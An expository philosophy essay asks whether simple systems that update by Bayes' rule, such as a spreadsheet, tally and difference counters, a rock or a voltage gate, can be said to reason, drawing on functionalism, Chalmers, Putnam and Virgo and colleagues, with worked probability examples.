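# Bayesian inference in simple systems, and what it shows about attributing cognition

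## Bayes' rule, functionalism and the question

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability theory that gives how much new evidence should change the probability someone assigns to a hypothesis. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose friend Richard Price published the founding essay after Bayes died in 1761. For most of its history, people treated the rule as a standard for how people should revise their opinions. In recent decades, cognitive scientists have also used it to describe how human minds work, and some researchers now describe large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, in the same way.

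But much simpler things also fit the description. A spreadsheet with one formula can apply Bayes' rule without error, and one can describe a bacterium or a single neuron as updating probabilities. Few people would say that a spreadsheet reasons, but if updating by Bayes' rule is reasoning, then very simple things reason. Otherwise, showing that a brain or a language model updates by Bayes' rule is not enough to show that it reasons. Whether such updating counts as reasoning depends partly on what "updating by Bayes' rule" means for a physical object, and partly on what one thinks a mind is.

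### Bayes' rule

Take a hypothesis H and some evidence E. The prior, P(H), is the probability of H before the evidence comes in, and the posterior, P(H given E), is its probability afterwards. In probability form the rule reads:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

P(E given H), which statisticians call the likelihood, measures how strongly the hypothesis predicts the evidence. The denominator, P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H), is the total probability of the evidence, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

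Bayes' rule is easier to calculate with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 in favor has a 7/12 chance of winning. In the odds form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, P(E given H) divided by P(E given not H). For a positive result on a medical test, that ratio is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate.

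Suppose a disease affects 1% of a population, so that the prior odds for a randomly chosen person are 1 to 99. A test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people, which gives a positive result a likelihood ratio of 10. After one positive result the odds are 10 to 99, a probability of 10/109, or 9.2%. After a second, independent positive result they are 100 to 99, or 50.3%. The probability is still only about half, even though the test is fairly good, because the disease is so rare. "Independent" means that among people with the same disease status, one result does not help to predict the other. If something in a healthy patient's blood caused the first false positive and will cause another, the second result adds almost no evidence.

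The two results were equally strong evidence, yet the first raised the probability by about 8 percentage points and the second by about 41. In log odds, the two increases are equal. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition, so the posterior log odds are the prior log odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In base 2, where the unit is the bit, the patient starts at −6.63 and each positive result adds 3.32, giving −3.31 after the first and just above zero after the second. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, recommends the scale more because it helps readers understand strength of evidence than because it is convenient. The scale also bears on the puzzle, because updating on independent evidence with known likelihood ratios then requires only addition, which a great many devices can do.

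So far, the patient's disease status has not changed between tests. Often the quantity being inferred does change, as a ship's position does, or the amount of sugar in the water around a bacterium. Bayesian filtering handles such cases by alternating two steps. The first updates the current probabilities using a model of how the hidden state tends to change, and the second applies Bayes' rule to the next observation. If half of all infected patients recover between the two tests and 1% of healthy people catch the disease, the 9.2% from the first result falls to 5.5% before the second test. A second positive result then raises it to 36.8%, compared with 50.3% when the disease status is fixed. In a filter like this, evidence loses weight as it ages. When the hypothesis is fixed and the results are independent, their age and order make no difference. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting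 Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, treat inference about a fixed quantity as the special case of filtering in which the hidden state never changes.

None of this settles what the probabilities are. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), the philosopher Rescorla treats credence, the degree to which an agent believes something, as the core notion. Credences belong to the agent and can be badly wrong about the world. For example, someone may give heads a probability of 0.5 when the coin lands heads 30% of the time. Rescorla notes that Bayesians today usually don't say what it takes to have a credence and treat the notion as primitive. That is reasonable if everyone already agrees that the subject has beliefs, but it doesn't help us decide whether a spreadsheet or a bacterium has any.

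### Functionalism and the sufficiency of computation

Functionalism is the most obvious place to look for help, since it is a theory of what makes a state a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), it is the doctrine that a mental state's type depends on the role the state plays in a system, not on what the system is made of. On a deliberately crude version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce distress, a wish to be rid of it, and wincing. A certain kind of nerve activity might play that role in humans. If something else played it in a Martian made of silicon, the Martian would be in pain too.

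A mental state's causal role includes its relations to other mental states, which separates functionalism from behaviourism, the older view that tied each mental state directly to behaviour. Believing that it will rain leads someone to take an umbrella only in combination with other mental states, such as wanting to stay dry. Hilary Putnam's early version of functionalism, from the 1960s, identified mental states with states in a machine table, a list of instructions of the form "if in this state and given this input, go to that state and produce that output". Most later functionalists gave up this identification, because each state in the table is a state of the whole machine, while a person has many beliefs and desires at once. They kept the idea that causal role is what counts. So a functionalist can ask whether the number in a cell of a Bayesian spreadsheet plays enough of the role of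 a belief, but functionalism alone does not determine how much is enough.

A stronger thesis is that the right computation is sufficient for a mind. The philosopher Chalmers (2012) argues for it in full in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993. He begins with implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out. A system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. This requires a mapping from physical states to formal states such that, for every transition the computation specifies, being in the corresponding physical state with the corresponding input would reliably cause the corresponding next state. The mapping must hold even for transitions that never occur.

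Chalmers then argues that most mental properties depend only on the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. If a surgeon replaced a neuron with a chip that responded to every input in the same way, the pattern would survive, and so would the person's beliefs. Flying is different because an aeroplane that lands keeps its internal organisation but is no longer flying. A sufficiently detailed computation can specify any such causal pattern, so any system that implements that computation will have the mental properties that depend on the pattern. The exceptions are properties that depend partly on a system's surroundings, such as knowledge, since nobody can know something that is false.

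John Searle and others reject the thesis, holding that a system could run any program and still have no mind. Another worry is about implementation. Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that the thesis would imply that rocks have minds if Putnam and Searle were right that almost every physical system implements every finite computation.

Accepting the thesis does not solve the puzzle about Bayes' rule. Chalmers grants that a stomach implements some computation, since every physical system does. But a workstation running that computation digests nothing, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion. The thesis is that cognition differs, because some computations do make a system cognitive. One can accept this and still deny that Bayesian updating is one of those computations.

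### Marr's three levels

People can also easily be vague about what a system is supposed to compute, and how. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing device. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and how the device represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level covers the physical material that carries out the procedure.

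Marr's example was a cash register, which is summarised in the University of Edinburgh course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. The top level is the theory of addition. Addition is the right operation for a shop because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the bill, and returning an item should cancel its price. The middle level is a procedure, which is to add the least significant digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the wires and transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure, although the physical materials are quite different.

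The same levels apply to the medical example. The clinic wants to know the probability of disease given the test results. It could find this by multiplying odds, adding log odds, or reading the answer off a card prepared in advance, and it could use paper or a chip for any of these. A clinic that uses the card gets exactly the right posteriors, though nobody there calculates them. "This system does Bayesian inference" can therefore be true at the computational level and false at the algorithmic level.

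### Four claims

Someone who calls a system Bayesian may be making any of four claims about it, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The most modest claim is that the system's behaviour fits Bayes' rule. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, call models of this kind black-box models, which relate inputs to outputs without specifying what happens in between. Analysts use Bayesian models to predict stock markets and monitor water quality without concluding that the market or the water is calculating. Likewise, a good fit between a Bayesian model and human performance doesn't show how people produce that performance. Scientific American's *Are Brains Bayesian?*, a sceptical account of a New York University conference, likens inferring a mechanism from a fit to concluding that falcons use jet propulsion because falcons and fighter jets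 both fly well. At the conference, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers said that a modeller who can adjust the priors can reproduce almost any performance. If he is right, a fit is much more informative when the modeller had to set the prior before seeing the data.

A different claim is that one can consistently interpret the system's internal states as beliefs. Virgo and colleagues make this exact with an interpretation map, a function that assigns to each physical state a probability distribution over some hidden variable. The interpretation also needs a model of how the hidden variable produces the system's inputs. It is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system from one state to another, updating the old state's distribution by Bayes' rule under that model gives the new state's distribution. The model may be quite wrong about the actual environment, so a reasoner's beliefs can be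 coherent but false. Whether a proposed interpretation is consistent is an empirical matter, because one can in principle measure how the system changes state. But a system generally has many consistent interpretations, as *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out, and its internal dynamics do not determine which one to adopt. Virgo and colleagues leave open that something outside the dynamics might, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for.

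The third claim is that the system itself computes and represents a posterior, which it uses in later processing, and not just that an observer could work one out. Rescorla defends a claim of this sort about people, arguing that priors and posteriors are real mental states between input and output. The brain need not list probabilities one by one. It might encode them implicitly, for instance in a population of neurons whose spike counts fix the mean and spread of a bell curve. The main evidence is that people's responses shift as they would if a prior were changing. In a 2011 virtual-reality study of distance estimation by Petzschner and Glasauer, participants' responses leaned towards the middle of the range of distances, and apart from a few training trials they had no feedback that could have taught them to respond that way. Rescorla thinks the best explanation is that they were updating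 a prior over distances, but concedes that a rival explanation could still turn up. In *Bayes in the Brain*, Colombo and Seriès more cautiously hold that Bayesian models in neuroscience are, for now, tools for predicting and organising data about performance, and do not explain the mechanism.

Williams and Drayson argue that this last disagreement, about whether to take a model as true or merely useful, is separate from the difference between fitting behaviour and describing a mechanism. A model that covers only inputs and outputs can still be a true description of behaviour.

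The fourth claim, that the system reasons or believes things, does not follow from the mathematics of Bayesian updating. Rescorla observes that the same probability curve could describe a prior about speed, size or distance. Something beyond the curve must therefore make a state a belief about speed, and theories of reasoning and belief differ over what that is and what else they require. A system that breaks Bayes' rule may still be reasoning. The rule began as a norm, and people who ignore how rare a disease is when they read a test result are still reasoning, even though they do it badly.

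Consciousness is a further question. Chalmers distinguishes psychological properties, such as belief and learning, which concern what a mind does, from phenomenal properties, which concern how it feels. A causal role may be all there is to believing something. The claim that it is also all there is to feeling something is much more contentious, although some functionalists accept it. Chalmers thinks that the right organisation brings experience with it, but he needs a separate argument to show this. If two systems had the same organisation but different experiences, one using a neural circuit where the other used a silicon one, both circuits could be installed in one head with a switch between them. Flipping the switch could then change the person's experience from red to blue and back without the person ever being able to notice, which Chalmers finds absurd. If the argument works, it covers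 systems that share their fine-grained organisation with a conscious brain. It leaves open what, if anything, other systems feel, however well they update.

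## A spreadsheet and a counter

A spreadsheet can apply Bayes' rule with four cells. For the medical test, cell A1 holds the prior probability of disease, 0.01. Cell A2 holds the probability of a positive result in a patient who has the disease, 0.9, and cell A3 holds the probability of one in a healthy patient, 0.09. Cell A4 holds the formula

A1 × A2 / (A1 × A2 + (1 − A1) × A3)

and shows 0.092, the same 9.2% that comes from multiplying odds. If the user changes the prior to 0.1, perhaps because the patient has symptoms, A4 changes to 0.526.

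The user can give each result in a series of tests its own row. The user types a plus or a minus sign, the formula selects the likelihoods for that sign, and the prior in each new row is copied from the posterior in the row above. Two positive results give 50.3%, as before, while a positive result followed by a negative one brings the probability back down to 1.1%.

If we accept the user's labels for the cells, the sheet meets a fairly demanding standard. Its output matches Bayes' rule, and it also represents the posterior, because one cell contains the posterior and the next row's formula uses it. Anyone can check this by clicking on the cells, whereas psychologists have to infer people's priors and posteriors from behaviour.

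### What the user supplies

The sheet only does arithmetic, and people do the rest. They chose to compare two hypotheses, disease and no disease, and left out others, such as the laboratory mixing up two patients' samples. They found in a trial that the test detects 90% of cases, and they read the test strip as positive. Someone also has to decide whether the answer, 9.2%, is high enough to justify a second test.

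The sheet checks none of this. If a nurse enters the same result twice by mistake, the probability rises to 50.3%, although the patient has taken only one test. If someone types 1.4 as the prior, A4 shows 1.029, which cannot be a probability.

The user also supplies the meaning of the cells. An engineer could use the same sheet, with the same numbers, for a factory where 1% of parts have cracks and a scanner flags 90% of the cracked parts and 9% of the sound ones. The numbers don't have to be probabilities or describe anyone's uncertainty. If 1% of a liquid is dye, and a filter lets through 90% of the dye and 9% of everything else, A4 gives the proportion of dye in the filtered liquid.

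So whether the sheet performs an inference depends partly on how someone reads it, but some readings are better than others. If someone labeled A4 as the patient's age, the way the sheet changes would soon contradict the label. The definitions given by Virgo and colleagues provide an exact test of whether a reading fits.

### The consistency equation

A machine, in their sense, has a set of possible states and a set of possible inputs. It also has a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every combination of current state and input. In a deterministic machine, like the spreadsheet, each combination leads to one next state with probability 1.

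The observer then adds an interpretation map, ψ, and a model, φ. On this reading, ψ(h given y) is the probability of hypothesis h when the machine is in state y, and φ(s given h) is the probability of input s if h is true. The probability that the next input is s, written ψ(s given y), is then the sum of ψ(h given y) × φ(s given h) over all the hypotheses.

In the simplest case, the truth about h stays fixed and the inputs are independent once we know h. The reading is then consistent if, whenever input s can take the machine from state y to state y′, this equation holds for every hypothesis:

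ψ(h given y) × φ(s given h) = ψ(s given y) × ψ(h given y′)

Bayes' rule has the same form if we multiply both sides by the probability of the evidence:

P(h) × P(s given h) = P(s) × P(h given s)

| Bayes' rule | Consistency equation | What it means for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| P(h), the prior | ψ(h given y) | The belief that the reading assigns to the state before the input |
| P(s given h), the likelihood | φ(s given h) | How strongly h predicts the input, according to the model |
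| P(s), the probability of the evidence | ψ(s given y) | How strongly the reading predicts the input before it arrives |
| P(h given s), the posterior | ψ(h given y′) | The belief that the reading assigns to the state after the input |

The posterior is whatever belief the reading assigns to the machine's next state. The equation requires only that the machine end up in a state with the right label, not that it multiply or divide anything. Like Chalmers's conditions for implementation, this requirement also covers transitions that never occur. If the machine is partly random, it matters which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

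No term in the equation refers to where the inputs come from, so whether a reading is consistent depends only on how the machine changes state. A machine can therefore keep a consistent reading even after someone moves it to surroundings where all its predictions fail.

The equation also fails to constrain how a machine responds to an input that the reading gave a probability of zero, because both sides are then zero whatever the machine does. Virgo and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state machine. On their reading, one state is undecided between two hypotheses, and each of the other states is certain of one of them. From the undecided state, either input takes the machine to the state that is certain of the matching hypothesis. If the opposite input then arrives, the machine may go to any state, even at random, and the reading still counts as consistent. So the test is weakest for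 readings that attribute certainty, because those readings give some inputs a probability of zero.

### Two counters

Some machines need to do very little to satisfy the equation. Statisticians often choose a family of probability distributions, called a conjugate prior, that makes updating easy. If the prior belongs to the family, so does the posterior, and updating changes only the few numbers that identify the member of the family. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, explain that the definition of a consistent reading reverses this method. Statisticians start with a family and a model and look for the rule that updates the numbers, whereas applying the definition means starting with a machine that updates some numbers and checking whether any family and model would fit.

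Virgo and colleagues give two examples, both counters that receive a series of inputs, each +1 or −1. The inputs could come from a sensor that detects the results of coin tosses and sends +1 for heads and −1 for tails.

The tally counter stores two numbers, which start at (1, 1). It adds one to the left number for each +1 and one to the right number for each −1. After three +1s and one −1, they are (4, 2).

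We can read the tally counter as estimating the coin's bias, h, the probability that a toss gives +1. Suppose that the belief we assign to state (i, j) is proportional to

h^(i−1) × (1 − h)^(j−1)

which statisticians call a beta distribution. At (1, 1) this is flat, so every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. When a +1 arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the distribution by h, the likelihood of a +1. That raises the exponent of h by one, which gives exactly the distribution for (i + 1, j), the state that the counter moves to. A −1 multiplies the distribution by 1 − h and works in the same way. The reading is therefore consistent, although the counter never does anything except add one.

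The probability of +1 on the next toss is the average bias, which for a beta distribution is i / (i + j). At (4, 2) that is 4/6, or 0.667. This is lower than the observed frequency of +1, 75%, because four tosses are not enough to outweigh a prior centred on one half.

The difference counter stores a single number, k, which starts at 0. It goes up by one for each +1 and down by one for each −1, so after the same four tosses k is 2. Suppose there are only two possible coins, one that gives +1 on 75% of tosses and one that gives it on 25%, and that we start by thinking them equally likely. A +1 is three times as probable with the 75% coin, so it multiplies the odds of that coin by 3. A −1 divides the odds by 3. The odds are therefore 3^k to 1, and the probability that it is the 75% coin is

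3^k / (1 + 3^k) = 1 / (1 + 3^(−k))

At k = 2 this is 0.9. The probability of +1 on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.70. (The formulas that Virgo and colleagues print for these examples contain small slips. Their model for the coin's bias has the two inputs the wrong way round, and their formula for this posterior has an extra factor of 2 and the wrong sign in the exponent.)

We can check one step against the consistency equation. At k = 1 the probability of the 75% coin is 0.75, and the probability of another +1 is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.625. If a +1 then arrives, the left side of the equation is 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.5625. The right side is 0.625 × 0.9, which is also 0.5625.

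On this reading, k is the base-3 logarithm of the odds, so each piece of evidence moves the counter one step up or down.

### One machine, several beliefs

The tally counter also tracks the difference, since its two numbers determine it. Virgo and colleagues show that any consistent reading of the difference counter therefore also applies to the tally counter. At (4, 2) the difference is 2, so the two-coin reading assigns a probability of 0.9 to the 75% coin and 0.70 to another +1. The unknown-bias reading of the same counter in the same state assigns 0.667 to another +1.

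The gap can become much larger. Suppose that after 100 tosses the counter has received 60 +1s and 40 −1s, which puts it at (61, 41). On the unknown-bias reading, the probability of another +1 is 0.598. On the two-coin reading, the odds in favour of the 75% coin are about 3.5 billion to 1, and the probability of another +1 is almost exactly 0.75. If the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, then on the two-coin reading the counter is nearly certain of something false, even though all 100 updates followed Bayes' rule.

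Both readings can also miss an obvious pattern. If the tosses alternate, starting with +1, then after any even number of tosses both readings give a probability of 0.5 that the next toss is +1. Both models treat the tosses as independent, and neither the tally nor the difference records their order.

Even the difference counter has many consistent readings. If one possible coin gives +1 on 60% of tosses and the other on 40%, k = 2 means a 69.2% probability that the coin is the 60% one. If the rates are 90% and 10%, k = 2 means a 98.8% probability that it is the 90% one. We could also start from a prior other than even odds. Someone who measured every part of the counter would learn that k was 2 but could not tell what degree of confidence that represented.

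But the difference counter rules out some readings. Suppose we read it as choosing between the 75% coin and a fair one. A +1 should then multiply the odds of the 75% coin by 1.5, and a −1 should halve them. One of each should leave the odds at three quarters of what they were, but the counter returns to where it started, so this reading is inconsistent. The unknown-bias reading with a flat prior fails too. We should be far more confident that the coin is roughly fair after 50 heads and 50 tails than after one of each, but k is 0 in both cases.

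The tally counter allows all of these readings because it keeps more of the evidence. A recorder that stored the whole sequence of tosses would allow even more. Some other machines allow only trivial readings, which assign the same belief to every state. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* describes the interpretation as the observer's choice, but the patterns in the machine's behaviour that make it possible as real. This description fits both counters.

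### Could anything select one reading?

If the machine's internal dynamics can't settle which reading is right, perhaps its purpose can. Suppose a magician builds the difference counter to find out which of two trick coins is on the table. The two-coin reading then seems better justified than the others, because the magician had those two coins in mind.

Suppose a shopkeeper buys the counter second-hand and attaches it to a sensor at the shop door, which sends +1 when someone comes in and −1 when someone leaves. When k is 2, there are two people in the shop. The two-coin reading is still consistent, since the counter changes state exactly as it did before, but nobody has any use for it. The consistency equation therefore does not distinguish a device for making inferences from a device for counting customers. The difference lies in what people use the device for, and the designer and the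 shopkeeper disagree about that. Most people would probably side with the shopkeeper, but that judgement concerns how we talk about tools rather than the counter itself.

An organism has no designer or user, so the natural substitute is its evolutionary history. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, leave history out of their own definition of an agent, but they point to an algorithm for finding agents that does take account of how a system came about. History may well determine which quantity a state tracks, but it is less likely to determine the exact belief, because natural selection can only favour differences that affect what an organism does. If an animal would behave the same way whether it gave some event a probability of 0.667 or 0.70, selection could not have favoured one belief over the other. A designer's intentions can be just as vague, since someone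 who wanted "something that keeps track of the coin" has not chosen a prior.

Another suggestion is to choose the model that matches the machine's actual surroundings. If someone drew the coin from a bag with equal numbers of 75% and 25% coins, the two-coin reading would be right. Biehl and Virgo contrast their approach with early work on the free energy principle, a theory that describes organisms as performing approximate Bayesian inference about the world. In that work, the model comes from the environment and so cannot differ from it. Applying this rule to the counters would remove much of the observer's freedom. But it would mean that no machine could have a mistaken model of the world, and people clearly have mistaken models.

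Actions might also help us choose between the readings. Neither counter acts on anything, and Biehl and Virgo call a Bayesian reasoner an agent only if it also has a goal and its outputs are the best actions available, given its beliefs and that goal. Suppose that a ticket costs 68 cents and pays a dollar if the next toss is +1. With the tally counter at (4, 2), buying the ticket gains 2 cents on average under the two-coin reading and loses 1.3 cents under the unknown-bias reading. If we connect the counter to a device that buys the ticket, that seems to favour the two-coin reading.

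It does so only if the device's goal is to make money. The unknown-bias reading fits equally well if owning a ticket is itself worth a couple of cents to the device. In Biehl and Virgo's framework the goal is part of the interpretation, so the observer chooses that too. Each further choice the device makes would rule out some combinations of belief and goal, though it might leave many others. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) treat beliefs and goals together from the start, and interpret systems as having states that combine features of beliefs with features of desires.

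### Borrowed meaning

The choice of reading seems easy for the spreadsheet. It is about a disease because the doctor who uses it says so. But one could reply that all of its meaning then belongs to the doctor, and that the sheet itself has no beliefs.

In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Hauser and Rapaport (2005) debate the same reply for a simpler device. Hauser argues that a pocket calculator thinks, because it calculates and calculating is thinking. One reply, which Searle holds, is that the calculator doesn't really calculate, because its symbols mean something only to us. Hauser objects that the only difference Searle seems to identify between a person and a machine is that calculating feels like something to the person. He argues that if this is the test, nobody could know that anyone else was thinking.

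Hauser takes the philosopher Fred Dretske more seriously. Dretske says computers lack a causal connection between their symbols and the things those symbols stand for. The sight or sound of a dog can bring a person's belief about dogs to mind, but it has no effect on a sentence about dogs in a computer's memory. Hauser replies that Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, could write meaningfully about things she could not see or hear, so the connection can't need to be very direct. He adds that nobody perceives numbers. If meaning "two" requires only the ability to count something, he thinks a calculator that could count its own key presses would qualify.

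Rapaport doubts that an ordinary calculator can count its key presses, but he thinks it does connect the numerals on its buttons with numbers in its circuits. In his view, this is enough for thinking in a minimal sense, which requires only one mental ability, but not in the maximal sense, which requires all or most of them. The calculator doesn't know what addition is, and it can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers.

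Even if Hauser and Rapaport are right about numerals, their arguments might show that "0.092" in cell A4 means a number, but not that it means the probability of a disease, since the same number could equally be about cracks or dye. Dretske's requirement also has more force here than for a calculator, because blood samples, unlike numbers, can cause things to happen. When a doctor types in every result, the patient's blood affects the sheet only through the doctor.

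We could change that by connecting the sheet to a laboratory analyser that enters the results automatically. The state of the blood would then cause the entries, and the sheet would depend on its user for one less thing. But a causal connection doesn't determine everything that the user's reading does. The tally counter is connected to the coin in the same way whether we read it as estimating an unknown bias or as choosing between two coins. The connection might make the counter's state about the coin, but it would not determine whether the counter's probability for heads was 0.667 or 0.70.

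Another possibility is that the doctor does the inference, with the sheet as an aid. Munroe, in *What's So Special About Reasoning?*, notes that people often use outside objects when they update their beliefs, such as a whiteboard for a proof or an abacus for a sum. Rapaport considers the stronger claim that an abacus never calculates and only the person using it does. He rejects this because he thinks anything that carries out a procedure for calculating is calculating. The two positions are compatible if calculating a posterior and revising a belief are different things. The sheet calculates the posterior, while the doctor comes to think that the patient is probably healthy and decides whether to order another test. If the doctor never looks at the screen, the sheet has still calculated the posterior, but nobody has revised a belief.

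Some philosophers deny that borrowed meaning separates machines from people. They argue that natural selection gave human brain states their functions, much as the shopkeeper gave the counter a new function by putting it at the door, and that there is no deeper fact about what either means. If they are right, we can't refuse to call the spreadsheet a reasoner just because its meaning comes from somewhere else, since ours does too. The objection has to be that this particular spreadsheet has no contact with patients except through the doctor and no use of its own for the answer. Being a spreadsheet can't be what rules it out, since a large enough spreadsheet could do all the arithmetic of a language model.

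## A rock and a recording

The difference counter has many consistent readings, but it also rules some out. If every object had every reading, we would learn nothing about an object by calling it Bayesian. Philosophers have long argued about the same problem for computation. Hilary Putnam had done more than any other philosopher to establish computational functionalism, according to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), but in 1988 he argued that an ordinary rock implements every program of a certain kind, and he took this as a reason to give functionalism up.

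### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam's argument, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each one. In the basic version, the automaton has no inputs or outputs. Suppose it alternates between two states, A and B, in the sequence ABABABA.

Suppose we observe a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings constantly disturb it, and Putnam argues that it is therefore never in exactly the same microscopic condition twice. We can call its conditions during the first minute s1, those during the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. We can then define physical state a as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and physical state b as being in s2, s4 or s6. Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through abababa. If we label a as A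 and b as B, it has gone through the automaton's states in the right order.

The same method works for any automaton without inputs. If the automaton goes through the states ABCABCA, we group the first, fourth and seventh minutes as A, the second and fifth as B, and the third and sixth as C. For a longer run, we cut the time into smaller pieces.

Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, points out that legitimate physical states are often groupings too, which weakens the objection that grouping unrelated conditions like this is cheating. Many different electrical signals in different parts of a computer can all count as the same state. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, also declines to rely on this objection. He sees no objective line between natural and unnatural groupings, and the line would have to be objective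 if having a mind is an objective matter.

John Searle argued, similarly but less formally, that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar. As Sprevak reconstructs the argument, a typical wall contains more than 10^25 atoms, all of them moving, so some pattern in their motion almost certainly matches the pattern of activity in a computer running the program. Putnam's argument is stronger because he gave a method for finding such a pattern, while Searle didn't prove that one exists.

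Putnam accepted that a rock can't implement an automaton that needs particular physical inputs and outputs, such as light and speech. But he argued that anything with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that would produce that behaviour. A system's internal workings would then make no difference, and functionalism would reduce to behaviourism.

### Transitions that did not happen

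Chalmers replies that the rock matches only one run of the automaton, while an implementation has to match the whole table. The rock went from a to b at 12:01, but it might not have if a truck had driven past. The groups of the rock's physical conditions contain only those that actually occurred, so they don't determine what it would have done in slightly different surroundings. The table may also include states that never come up during the run, such as a C that leads to a D, and Putnam's method assigns no physical condition to them.

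But he then shows that a small addition to the rock gets around both objections. The addition is a clock, which goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose the automaton's table contains two separate loops, one between A and B and the other between C and D. With the dial at 1, we label the clock's successive states A, B, A, B and so on, and with the dial at 2, we label them C, D, C, D. The clock is reliable, so the truck no longer matters. And if someone had turned the dial to 2, the system would have gone from C to D, as the table requires. So if we tape a wristwatch and a dial with enough settings to the rock, it implements every automaton that has no inputs. (Strictly, the clock must never run out of new states.) Chalmers thinks most physical systems already contain something that would serve as a dial, and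 probably something that would serve as a clock.

He concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong way to describe a mind. They can only follow a fixed path that eventually loops. A person would have acted differently in different circumstances, but a videotape of the person's life would play the same way regardless.

When an automaton takes inputs, the clock is not enough, because it ignores them. But a system can still implement the automaton trivially if it records every input. Each possible history then leaves the system in a different physical state, and we can label that state with whatever state the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. Chalmers imagines a device that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and an automaton that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If we add a recorder and a dial to the device, it implements the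 prime tester. He finds this counterintuitive but thinks we have to accept it, at least for automata whose states have no internal structure.

Chalmers's solution is to use automata whose states have parts. The table shows how each part depends on the others, and an implementation needs a separate physical region for each part. The transitions must also come out right for every combination of the parts' states. Cheating would therefore require a very large system, because each region would have to record what all the regions were doing at every step. A system with three parts would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. No actual rock comes close to this, but Chalmers admits that such a system is logically possible and would satisfy his definition, so he thinks the definition needs a further condition.

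Sprevak objects that this reply depends almost entirely on the requirement for separate parts, and that separate regions of space are the wrong way to define those parts. A system could store two parts of its state in the same place, for example as radio signals at different frequencies. He also thinks a rock could pass the test. We could divide it into neighbouring regions, apply Putnam's method to each, and treat whatever crosses the borders as inputs and outputs. He says extending this method to transitions that never happened is not hard, but he doesn't show how, and the calculation about tripling suggests it is very hard.

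Sprevak's other criticisms don't depend on rocks. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, keeps its data on a tape and its instructions in a separate control unit. If we redescribe it as a long list of parts, as Chalmers proposes, we lose that distinction, which matters to computer scientists. Sprevak also asks what the mapping between physical and abstract states is. If it depends on people's minds, we can't use it to explain minds. He would prefer to identify the parts of a system by what they represent, but that is little help to anyone who hopes to explain representation in terms of computation.

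### One gate, two computations

Shagrir agrees that rocks don't implement the complicated automata that might be minds, but he argues for the weaker claim that a single system can implement two complicated automata at once. His example starts with an electronic gate that has two inputs and one output. Voltages below 2.5 volts count as low, 2.5 to 5 volts as middle, and above 5 volts as high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

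| Inputs | Output | Reading 1: only high counts as 1 | Reading 2: middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0 and 1 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| High, high | High | 1 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 1 give 1 |

This is an AND gate on the first reading, giving 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate on the second, giving 1 if at least one input is 1. Neither reading groups unrelated conditions together, and both correctly describe what the gate would do with inputs it never receives. A large system built from gates like this would run two different programs of the same size. If running the right program is enough for a mind, one machine could have two minds.

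Chalmers accepts that one object could have two minds, as a computer running two AI programs might. Shagrir thinks the result makes it less plausible that computation is sufficient for a mind, partly because the second mind would be deluded and have no effect on anything. We could try to rule out the second mind by looking at what the outputs do. If only a high voltage moves a robot's arm, for example, the AND reading seems right. But in another robot a middle voltage might move the arm slowly, and we would have to decide whether slow movement counts as movement.

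The tally counter was similarly ambiguous, since it could be estimating a coin's bias or choosing between two coins. Both cases are very different from Putnam's rock, because their possible interpretations are limited. The gate can be AND or OR, but no choice of threshold makes it always give 1.

### Accepting the rock

Another option is to accept Putnam's conclusion about computation but deny that it matters. In *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, Schweizer (2019) supposes that scientists one day discover which program the human brain runs. On a liberal enough definition of running a program, a bucket of water runs the same one. To conclude that the bucket has a mind, we would also have to assume that running the program is sufficient for having one, and Schweizer sees no reason to believe that. Geologists don't have a simple sufficient condition for being a tectonic plate, and he doesn't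 see why psychologists should expect one for being a mind.

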